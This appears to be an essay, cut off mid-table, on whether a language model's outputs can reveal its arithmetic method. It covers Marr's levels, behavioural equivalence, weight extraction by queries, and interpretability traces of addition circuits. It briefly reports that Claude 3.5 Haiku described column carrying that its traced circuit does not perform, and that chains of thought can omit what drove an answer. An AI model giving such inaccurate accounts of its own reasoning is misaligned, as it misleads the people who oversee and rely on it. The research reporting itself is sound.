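# What a Model's Outputs Can and Cannot Reveal About How It Does Arithmetic

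## What does it mean to ask how a model worked out a sum?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Nobody programs a rule for addition into it, yet given "36+59=" most current models will continue with "95". It is easy to check whether that answer is right, but how the network arrived at it is a separate and hard question. People outside the company that built the model often have only its output to go on.

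There are at least three ways to work out that 36 + 59 = 95. Schools teach column addition, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9.

Another way runs two calculations side by side. One gives only a rough total, say somewhere from 88 to 97. The other ignores the tens and works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and in this range it is 95. Nothing carries at any point. (Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a method of roughly this kind inside their model Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

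The model could also look up the answer in a stored table. A table of 10,000 entries holds the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and the entry in row 36, column 59 is 95.

If the rough total is never too far off, all three procedures give the same answer to each of those 10,000 problems. They therefore compute the same function, because a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. They differ in their method, or algorithm, which is the sequence of internal steps that turns the problem into the answer. Asking how a model worked out a sum means asking which method it used, and a correct "95" doesn't show this because all three methods produce it.

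### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for this distinction come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision and used a cash register to explain his approach. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) describes three levels at which one has to understand such a machine.

The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, and none of them involves digits or carrying.

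Digits and carrying belong to the algorithmic level, which covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it performs on them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. The rule "carry when a column exceeds 9" works in decimal, needs a different threshold in binary and doesn't apply to Roman numerals, which have no columns. Marr noted that several algorithms are usually possible even for a fixed representation, and one may be faster while another tolerates small errors better.

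The implementation level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may use the same carrying algorithm as a register full of transistors, although they have no parts in common.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It carries over fairly well, with a complication at each end. At the top level, engineers build a cash register to add, whereas developers train a language model, at least at first, to predict the next piece of text, and sums are only a small part of that text. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in writing. So "the model counts" or "the model adds" can be an idealisation even as a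 description of the function, because the function a model computes is the full pattern of its outputs, including its mistakes.

People who ask how a model worked out a sum want an answer at the middle of Marr's levels, that of the algorithm. They want an account in terms such as "last digit", "rough total" and "carry", with some reason to believe that the network's internal numbers actually play those roles. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some interpretation of a trained network, the only algorithm one can name is the run of the network itself. A list of every multiplication in that run would be true but useless here, because the network runs in the same way when it writes a poem. The line between algorithm and implementation is not sharp in neural networks, as Ku and colleagues grant.

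### From the question to the answer

A model receives "36+59=" as tokens rather than as numbers. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, and software splits the text into them first. A token may be a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Depending on the model, 36 may be one token or two, and a long number may become several tokens of one to three digits each.

The network then makes one forward pass, a single run from the input to a prediction of the next token. Each token starts as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and the vectors go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the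 vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors halfway through the layer, after the attention step. If 36 and 59 sit at different positions, attention has to bring information about them together before anything can combine the two.

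A network's activations are the numbers it computes while working out an answer. They differ from problem to problem, while the weights, which are learned during training, stay the same. If a model carries a 1 while adding 36 and 59, its activations should contain some trace of that 1.

At the end of the pass the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

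$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only possible tokens were "95", "94" and "85", with logits of 9, 6 and 5. Their probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass on the longer text.

This makes the order of writing matter. People who add in columns start from the right, while a model writes its answer from the left. If its tokens are single digits, it has to write the 9 of 95 before the 5, and without the carry from the units that 9 would be an 8. The model must therefore account for the carry, by whatever method, during the first pass, before it writes the units digit.

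When a model writes out its steps first, later passes can read intermediate results, such as the 1 in "6+9=15, carry 1", instead of working them out internally. Ku and colleagues say this gives the model both extra information and the opportunity for extra computation. So "how does this model add?" may have two answers, one for when it replies at once and one for when it writes out steps. There may also be a third, that the model does not add at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from its "harness", the surrounding code that can call outside tools. If the harness includes a calculator, the calculator can do the sum.

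### What an outsider can see

Outputs come in several kinds, and they carry different information about the method.

1. The final answer. A correct one says very little, for the reason already given. A wrong one can say more: 85 is what column addition gives if the carry drops out, though other faults could also produce it.
2. Repeated samples. Software usually picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities or nearly so. Asking the same question many times therefore gives a distribution of answers and shows which wrong ones compete with 95. It is a slow instrument, since an error with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once in a thousand tries.
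3. Token probabilities. Where the provider releases them, they show the competition directly, including candidates that almost never get picked. They can also reveal an ability that the answers hide. van Duijn and colleagues give the case of a model that cannot reply in the format a test demands but still shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions. Probabilities are touchy, however. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that modest changes to the input can shift them substantially.
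4. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought. Later forward passes take this text as input, so it may have helped to produce the answer. It need not have. Shah and colleagues point to studies in which the written reasoning justified an answer that was already settled, or left out what had really driven it.
5. An explanation given afterwards, when somebody asks "how did you do that?" The 95 was on the page before the explanation began, so the explanation cannot have contributed to it. It is a new piece of text from new forward passes, and whether it describes the earlier ones correctly is something to test.

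None of these shows the method directly, because inferring internal steps from an output always requires a further assumption, such as that a longer chain of thought means a harder problem. Shah and colleagues call such assumptions linking hypotheses. They write about comparing models with people, where a match that looks strong under one linking hypothesis can weaken or vanish under another. I see no reason to think arithmetic is an exception.

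Everything on the list is behavioural evidence, meaning anything learned from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Internal evidence is anything learned by reading or changing the weights or activations. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, and add that behavioural study always uses a finite set of test inputs.

van Duijn and colleagues divide internal evidence further, in a way that matters for sums. A researcher might find that the activations encode whether 36+59 involves a carry. That shows that the information is present, and the network might still make no use of it. If the researcher then alters the activations so that they encode "no carry", and the answer changes from 95 to 85, there is good reason to think the network was using it.

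Marr thought that behaviour could reveal a method, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, and evidence mainly from human perception, not from recordings of neurons, persuaded them that the brain does not use it. The best evidence for their second algorithm also came from human perception.

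Researchers also often have to rely on outputs. Ku and colleagues point out that the weights of many leading models are not available outside the companies that made them. Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires the weights, so, according to van Duijn and colleagues, most such research covers small models and narrow tasks. Developers can study their own large models, but outsiders then have trouble replicating the results.

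### Why the method matters

In practice, it matters which of the three methods a model uses because they give the same answers only over a certain range, and the method determines what happens outside it. No one can test every sum. Testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 is manageable, but there are roughly $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers.

A perfect score on two-digit sums doesn't show how each of the three methods will do with longer numbers. The table has no row for 136, so it has no answer to 136+59. Column addition still works, with one more column. The method that combines a rough total with an exact last digit becomes less reliable as the numbers grow. Suppose its rough total is always within 2% of the truth. For two-digit sums, that never leaves more than one candidate with the right last digit. For 3,641+5,854, the true total is 9,495, and a margin of 2% on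 either side leaves nearly forty numbers that end in 5.

Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks can behave identically on a test while one relies on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail when conditions change.

Changing the number base is one way to change the conditions. Column addition works the same way in base nine, except that it carries at 9 instead of 10, so 36+58 comes to 105. A memorised base-ten table would still give 94. van Duijn and colleagues report, from work published in 2024, that language models did dramatically worse at arithmetic in base nine. The drop suggests that much of what those models had learned was specific to base ten. It does not show that they were using a table, because a column procedure that still carried at 10 would fail on the same problems.

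## What can a record of inputs and outputs establish in principle?

How much of a model's method could an outsider work out if they could ask it any question, as often as they liked, and keep a perfect record of the replies? Mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers asked versions of this question long before language models existed, and most of their answers are discouraging. Some later results about neural networks are much more encouraging, but they depend on conditions that language models don't meet.

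### Machines that no experiment can separate

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied this question in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input symbol, produces an output symbol and moves to a new state, which depends on the input and the old state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but can't see the internal states.

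A machine that adds two numbers, for example, needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". It receives the numbers one column at a time, from the right, and prints one digit of the answer per column. For 36+59, it starts in "no carry", receives the pair (6, 9), prints 5 and moves to "carry". It then receives (3, 5), prints 9 and moves back to "no carry". In Moore's definition the output depends on the state alone. Here it also depends on the latest input, which keeps the example small and doesn't affect the point.

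A different machine could do the same job without storing a carry. It stores the total of the latest column, here 15, and checks whether that total exceeds 9 only when the next column arrives. Column totals run from 0 to 19, so this machine has twenty states. The two machines print the same digits for every sum of every length, so no experiment on their inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

Moore showed that, in general, external experiments can identify a machine only up to behavioural equivalence. But they still reveal something about its internal structure. If you merge all the states that no further experiment could tell apart, you get the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states. In the twenty-state adder, the totals from 0 to 9 merge into "no carry" and those from 10 to 19 into "carry". So any machine that adds in this way must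 keep some record that separates columns that carry from columns that don't. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it stores the carry itself or something from which it later derives the carry.

This assumes unlimited experiments. Moore proved that after any finite number of them, there is always another machine that would have given the same outputs but behaves differently on some untried input. That machine might work like a combination lock, adding correctly until someone enters one particular sequence of a thousand columns.

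A finite set of tests can establish that an adding machine is always correct if the number of states it can have is limited. If a machine starts every sum in the same state and has at most $n$ states, any failure to add correctly will show up in some sequence of at most $n+1$ columns. For a machine with at most two states, that means three columns, and there are only a million sequences of three columns. A machine of that size that gets all of them right will add numbers of any length correctly. If the machine might have a thousand states, passing the same million tests doesn't guarantee this, and there are far too many sequences of 1,001 columns to test.

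A limit of this sort is useless in practice for a language model, because a single activation vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can take $2^{64{,}000}$ values.

### Changing the representation and the process together

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1970s when they disagreed about how the mind stores images. Some held that it stores them in a picture-like form, and others that it stores abstract descriptions made of propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, John Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural evidence could not show which view was right. A claim about how the mind represents things predicts almost nothing without a claim about the processes that work on the representation. Experiments therefore test both claims together, and a change in one can make up for a change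 in the other.

His proof is short. Let a model encode a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, $E(S)$, change it by a process $T$, and turn the result into a response by a process $D$. Now take a different kind of representation and a translation $f$ that assigns each old representation its own new one and that a computer can run in both directions. A rival model can then use

$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

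where $\circ$ means "applied after". When the three run in sequence, each $f$ meets an $f^{-1}$ and cancels, so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus.

Suppose the original model stores numbers in decimal and adds them column by column, while the rival stores each number as two remainders, one after division by 8 and one after division by 25. The rival adds each kind of remainder separately, subtracting 8 or 25 whenever a total reaches that value. For 36 + 59, it adds (4, 11) and (3, 9) to get (7, 20), and the only number below 200 with those remainders is 95. Each possible sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has a different pair of remainders, so the rival answers all 10,000 problems correctly without using decimal columns or carrying digits.

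The rival can add the remainders directly, though the formula for $T^*$ makes it look contrived, as if it had to translate back to decimal, add there and translate again. Anderson made this point with an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. An imagery model turns a grid of filled squares, a little at a time, until the letter is upright. A propositional model describes an R by its line segments and their angles to an axis, and turns it by changing only those angles, also a little at a time.

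The rival can also match the original's reaction times, since it takes one step for each step of the original. Anderson had to assume that each pair of matching steps could take equally long, and he thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. Response times reveal even less about a language model that answers at once, because for a prompt of a given length, a forward pass does essentially the same amount of computation for 2+2 as for 36+59.

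The proof doesn't apply to every rival, however, because the new representation has to keep every distinction that the old one made. A model that stored only the remainder after division by 25 would treat 36 and 61 as the same number, since both leave 11. It would then give 36+59 and 61+59 the same answer, and testing both sums would reveal the error.

Anderson did not conclude that psychologists should give up. An experiment can still refute a model, along with every other model that makes the same predictions. He also allowed that decisive physiological data could show which model was right, though he doubted that anyone would get them. Anyone with a neural network's weights can record every activation, which is a large advantage over brain science, though more than one account may still fit the recordings.

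### Weak and strong equivalence

Anderson's critics answered quickly. In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Frederick Hayes-Roth accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported the conclusions Anderson drew from it, and he counted five fallacies in the argument. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also objected, and Anderson replied to both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

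*Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988) distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two theories are weakly equivalent if the mechanisms they describe produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even if the mechanisms differ. They are strongly equivalent if the mechanisms also have the same internal states and the same rules leading from one state to the next. Column addition and the remainder method are weakly equivalent for numbers up to 99, but they are not strongly equivalent. A question about a model's method is a question about strong equivalence.

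Pylyshyn objects to Anderson that scientists always interpret inputs and outputs rather than working with bare lists of them. He imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. In one, each time comes from an equation added for that purpose. In the other, the time reflects how many operations the process has performed. He says any psychologist would prefer the second theory because it treats reaction time as a sign of how much internal processing took place.

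That seems right about practice, but it doesn't quite answer the proof. Anderson's rival also has an operation for each operation of the original, and it gets its times from them in the same way. Pylyshyn's example counts against a theory whose timing is added separately. It counts against a true mimic only where the mimic needs an ad hoc assumption, such as that the translations take no time. Anderson accepted simplicity and efficiency as grounds for choosing between theories. Both men therefore need grounds beyond the record of behaviour, and they disagree mainly about how much those grounds can settle.

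Pylyshyn also argues, more plausibly, that a claim can be true or false before anybody knows how to test it. "This model carries a one" is a definite claim about a network even if no prompt could confirm it. Anderson's proof therefore limits what outsiders can learn, but the question is still meaningful.

The same talk distinguishes rules that a system contains from rules that only describe its behavior. Early vision behaves as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but nobody thinks it consults a statement of that assumption. Similarly, a model that combines a rough total with an exact last digit gives answers that agree with the rule "carry when a column exceeds 9", although it never carries. Saying that the model "follows the carrying rule" is therefore accurate only as a description of its answers.

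A dispute over a language model called Centaur has revived this question. Its developers took an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on more than ten million decisions that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that many different internal organisations can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs. They found that on one standard decision task, language models without Centaur's extra training, given only a description of the task, fitted human behaviour about as well. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. This result shows that a good fit to human choices can't single out Centaur as the model that works as people do. It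 doesn't demonstrate two different mechanisms, because the models are probably rather similar inside.

### When outputs do give away the weights

There is a setting in which outputs reveal nearly everything. It involves networks built from ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input and one such unit:

$$f(x) = 3\,\max(0,\ 2x - 8)$$

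Its graph is flat up to $x = 4$ and then rises with slope 6. An experimenter who can try any $x$ and read $f(x)$ exactly will find the bend and the slope. They can't tell this network from $6\max(0, x-4)$, because multiplying a unit's input by a positive factor and dividing its output by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Renumbering the units within a layer of a larger network also leaves the function unchanged. These trivial symmetries don't alter the method in any interesting sense.

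In larger networks, each unit leaves a crease in the function at the inputs where the unit switches on. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used these creases to reconstruct networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). The direction of a crease gives the relative sizes of its unit's incoming weights. Creases from deeper units bend where they cross those from earlier layers, which helps to sort the units into layers. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert considered designs in which no layer is wider than the one before, and for every such design they constructed a network whose function fixes all its weights, up to rescaling and renumbering. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov treated the task as code-breaking in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They used about three million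 queries to extract a near-exact copy of a network with 100,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits.

This doesn't contradict Moore or Anderson. The experimenters knew beforehand that the machine was a ReLU network, which ruled out every other kind of machine that could compute the same function. Recovering the weights also amounts to looking inside the machine, and the experimenters would still have to work out what the weights do to learn its method.

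For a language model the approach breaks down much earlier. It requires inputs that the experimenter can vary continuously, so as to creep up on a crease from both sides. A prompt can contain 36 or 37, but the model has no token for a point a millionth of the way from one to the other. Compare these two functions:

$$\max(0,\ x-3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\max(0,\ x-3.5) - \max(0,\ x-4)$$

They have different creases and different numbers of units, but they give the same output at every whole number. An experimenter who can test only whole numbers could therefore never tell them apart.

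The outputs are also too coarse for the extraction methods, which need a number with many reliable decimals, while a chat window returns a token. Probabilities can be estimated by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but this takes many samples. If the model answers "95" to a prompt with a probability of 94%, estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 56,000 samples. Reducing the standard error to one in a million takes about 56 billion. Many current models also lack the sharp creases the methods rely on, because they use smooth functions in place of ReLU.

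Access to the raw scores, called logits, would help somewhat. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation vector by a fixed matrix, so an outsider can use the logits from many prompts to work out how many numbers that vector contains, which is the width of the network. The width doesn't show how the network adds.

### How large a table would have to be

A lookup table seems the hardest method to rule out from outside, because it can reproduce any finite record. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used one to attack a definition under which a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation lasting, say, an hour in which one party replies sensibly. Their machine finds a conversation that begins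 with exactly the words typed so far and prints its next line. The machine meets the definition for an hour, although it only searches a list.

Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. But he said it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds used different processes from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, finds the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour rather than in how it produces that behaviour. This disagreement hardly matters for arithmetic, since nobody doubts that a table of sums adds by lookup or that its answers can all be correct.

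Nobody could build Block's machine, and Block didn't need anyone to, because a single conceivable counterexample is enough to sink a definition. A language model, by contrast, has to fit on real hardware. The 10,000-entry table for numbers from 0 to 99 would take up a negligible part of a large model. For numbers of up to $d$ digits the number of entries is

$$10^d \times 10^d = 10^{2d}$$

which at twenty digits comes to $10^{40}$. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits altogether. Each weight would have to hold $10^{28}$ entries. The table outgrows such a model well before that. Sums of two six-digit numbers need a trillion entries of 21 bits, which is more than the whole model can store, whereas the table for five-digit numbers would take up only about 1% of it.

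This argument doesn't require testing all $10^{40}$ sums. If a model gets 1,000 randomly chosen twenty-digit sums right, then by standard statistics its error rate on such sums is very probably below 0.3%. A table with 0.3% of its rows missing is barely easier to store than a complete one. The sums must be chosen at random after training has ended, because otherwise a table of just those 1,000 sums could pass.

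So a model's outputs, together with a limit on its memory, rule out a pure table, one with a separate entry for every problem. An outsider can establish this without seeing the weights. But many compact methods remain that are compatible with a perfect score on twenty-digit sums. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two digits and a way to handle carries. A model that reads numbers in blocks of three digits could store the million sums of two blocks and use a procedure to carry between blocks. A method based on remainders would also work, with more or larger divisors.

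### The assumptions that fill the gap

Every positive result so far combined a record of behaviour with something known in advance, such as the number of states, the type of network or the size of the memory. Any inference from a language model's outputs to its method also depends on assumptions about the model, and it is better to state them.

Inferring a method from outputs first requires a list of candidate methods. Outputs can favour column addition over a lookup table only if somebody has thought of both, and they can't rule out a method that nobody has imagined. Pylyshyn was right that scientists in other fields don't despair over theories not yet invented, but the possibility of such theories makes their conclusions provisional. Neural networks also often use methods that no one had listed. For instance, two small networks trained on the same modular addition problems can learn different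 methods, known as Clock and Pizza.

Besides limited memory, a model that answers at once has a fixed number of layers in which to do the work. If a carry could move only one column per layer, a model with 40 layers would fail when adding 1 to a number made up of fifty 9s, because the carry from the last column changes the first digit of the answer. Reliable success on such sums would rule out carrying one column per layer, but not a method that handles several columns in parallel.

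We also have to assume that the tested problems are representative and that the model uses one method for all of them. It might instead look up small sums, which are common in its training text, and calculate large ones. A high average score can hide this difference. Shah and colleagues warn that a model may fit a dataset well overall and still fail on the few contrasts an experiment was designed to test. In arithmetic, those contrasts are the sums on which the candidate methods would give different answers, and a random sample may contain very few of them.

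Linking hypotheses, which connect a model's outputs to the process that produced them, are also assumptions. One example is that an answer of 85 instead of 95 means the model dropped a carry. Another is that a probability split between 85 and 95 reflects uncertainty about the carry. The outputs alone can't confirm either hypothesis.

The only remaining grounds for choosing an account are its simplicity and efficiency, and Anderson found that these criteria conflicted. He considered a single kind of representation simpler, because one set of laws would cover everything, but several kinds more efficient. His example was INTERLISP, a programming language that kept separate formats for lists, grids and strings of text because handling everything as lists would have been too slow. Efficiency also depends on the machine. Using remainders to add 36 and 59 looks awkward if you learned to add in columns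 with a pencil, but that is little evidence of which method takes less computation for a network.

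## What methods have been found inside language models that add?

Since 2024, several research groups have traced how language models compute short sums. In the methods they found, the model computes several partial facts about the answer in parallel, such as its rough size and its last digit, and outputs the number that fits them best. None of the groups reports finding column addition or a complete table of answers.

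The models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024. Even the most recent study, from May 2026, examines a 2024 model, so nothing below describes the newest systems. Nearly all the sums involve numbers below 1,000, and the models answer without writing out steps.

Researchers usually begin by looking for activations that vary regularly with the numbers being added. They then change those activations and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. They may ablate an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, or patch it, by replacing it with its value on a different prompt.

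### A rough total and an exact last digit

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Individual neurons in a large model are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a stand-in that imitates the model's MLPs with units called features, many of which respond to something a person can describe. Their largest stand-in for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to the output and to one another.

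To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted the results with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to the size of one number appears as a stripe parallel to an axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because 92+0, 46+46 and 0+92 all lie on the same diagonal. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as a grid of dots. The plot describes the feature completely for sums of this size because it includes every case.

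Two main paths run through the graph for 36+59. On the rough path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. A third path has intermediate precision.

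The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a small table, with 6 and 9 going in and 5 coming out. The researchers call them lookup table features and give a reason why the network needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Write that total, measured from the threshold, as $u(a) + v(b)$, where $u$ depends on the first number and $v$ on the second. Then

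$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The feature must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't sum to 5. So no single step can turn separate information about two numbers into a feature that is active exactly when they sum to 5. The network has to pick out particular combinations first, then group those with the same sum.

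The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers also tested it on Haiku itself. They took the features for "ends in 6" and reversed the sign of their activation. The features further along the exact path weakened, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The 9 was still right and the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if separate paths supply them. It may be a coincidence that 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if another 9 had replaced the 6, because suppressing "ends in 9" did not fit the same pattern. It gave 91, whereas 6+6 would have given 92. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the rough path weakened and the exact path did not.

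The same lookup feature, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year comes next. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Another example is a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45. When the researchers replaced the feature in the citation with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the last digit of 9+9. This is better evidence than the 98 above, because the researchers put in a specific alternative and got the matching digit.

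Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 both push towards an output of 9 and supply the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour using the 9 in the multiplication.

Haiku has therefore memorised the single-digit addition table, as many people have, but nothing in the graph corresponds to writing 5 and carrying 1. Yet the model described its method that way when the researchers asked. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

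### Many neurons with simple rules

Anthropic's researchers borrowed their square plots from an earlier study that worked with neurons directly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Its main results concern the smaller Llama, which has a single token for every number below 1,000, so "226-68=" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is one.

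The researchers first tested which parts of the network matter. They ran the model on "226-68=" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on another problem, such as "21+17=". The part mattered if this lowered the probability of 158, the correct answer, or raised that of 38, the answer to the other problem. Very few attention heads mattered. These heads copy information about a number or the operator to the last position, the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, could reliably recover the answer at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

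The parts that matter form what researchers call a circuit. To check that this one was sufficient, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. They then took the logit of the correct answer as a fraction of the highest logit, $NL$, and computed

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" stands for a model with every part averaged. The score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than averages. It came to 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

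The circuit still contained whole MLPs with thousands of neurons each. A neuron is one entry in the long list of numbers that an MLP computes halfway through its work. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds these vectors together, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

$$\text{output} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

A neuron with a large activation $a_n$ pushes strongly in the direction $\mathbf{v}_n$, which may raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to keep answering correctly. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator.

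Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others depend on only one of the two numbers, for instance on whether it is even, and tend to pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns and automatically checked each neuron against them. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one pattern. The researchers call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

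A few loose rules can together single out one number. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another raises even results, a third raises results that leave 3 after division by 5, and a fourth raises results from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets all four increases, so it has the highest logit.

If the rules work like this, removing one should lower accuracy on the problems it applies to, but only partly. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They then chose neurons separately for each problem, switching off those whose patterns fitted its numbers and answer. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer chosen this way was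 enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but slightly less combined push towards the correct number. The comparison therefore gave no support to the idea that the model goes wrong where too few rules apply. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that match their pattern, and others push too weakly towards the right answer.

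A bag of heuristics is still an algorithm in Marr's sense, although the study's title says that models do arithmetic "without algorithms". Column addition is guaranteed to give the right answer to every sum if each step is right, whereas the heuristics give the right answer only where their many small effects happen to add up correctly. Each heuristic covers hundreds or thousands of problems, so the method isn't memorisation in the sense of storing one entry per problem.

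The evidence is somewhat circular, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, because people chose the list of patterns by looking at the plots. Neurons that together carry out a more complicated computation could seem to follow unrelated rules to someone whose list contains only simple ones.

### Numbers on circles

Many of the rules depend on remainders, for example whether a result is even. The way language models represent numbers explains this. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and collected its activation vectors after the first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into regular waves, and found particularly strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Another component of the vectors grew almost steadily as the input number increased from 0 to 99.

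A wave with period 10 has the same height at 6, 16, 26 and 36, so it carries information about the last digit. A single wave isn't enough to identify the digit, because it passes through most heights twice per cycle. Together, a sine wave and a cosine wave with this period identify it by placing each number on a circle that takes ten steps to go round. These representations are called Fourier features.

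Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number $a$ by nine quantities, the number itself and its position on four circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

A matrix fitted to the data maps these nine quantities into the model's much longer activation vector. If you plot one of the circles with the steady component as height, successive numbers wind upwards like a spring, so the researchers call the shape a helix.

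On circles, adding means turning. To add 9 to 6 on the ten-step circle, start at position 6 and move nine steps on. This takes you past the starting point to position 5. The same sum on all four circles looks like this:

| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
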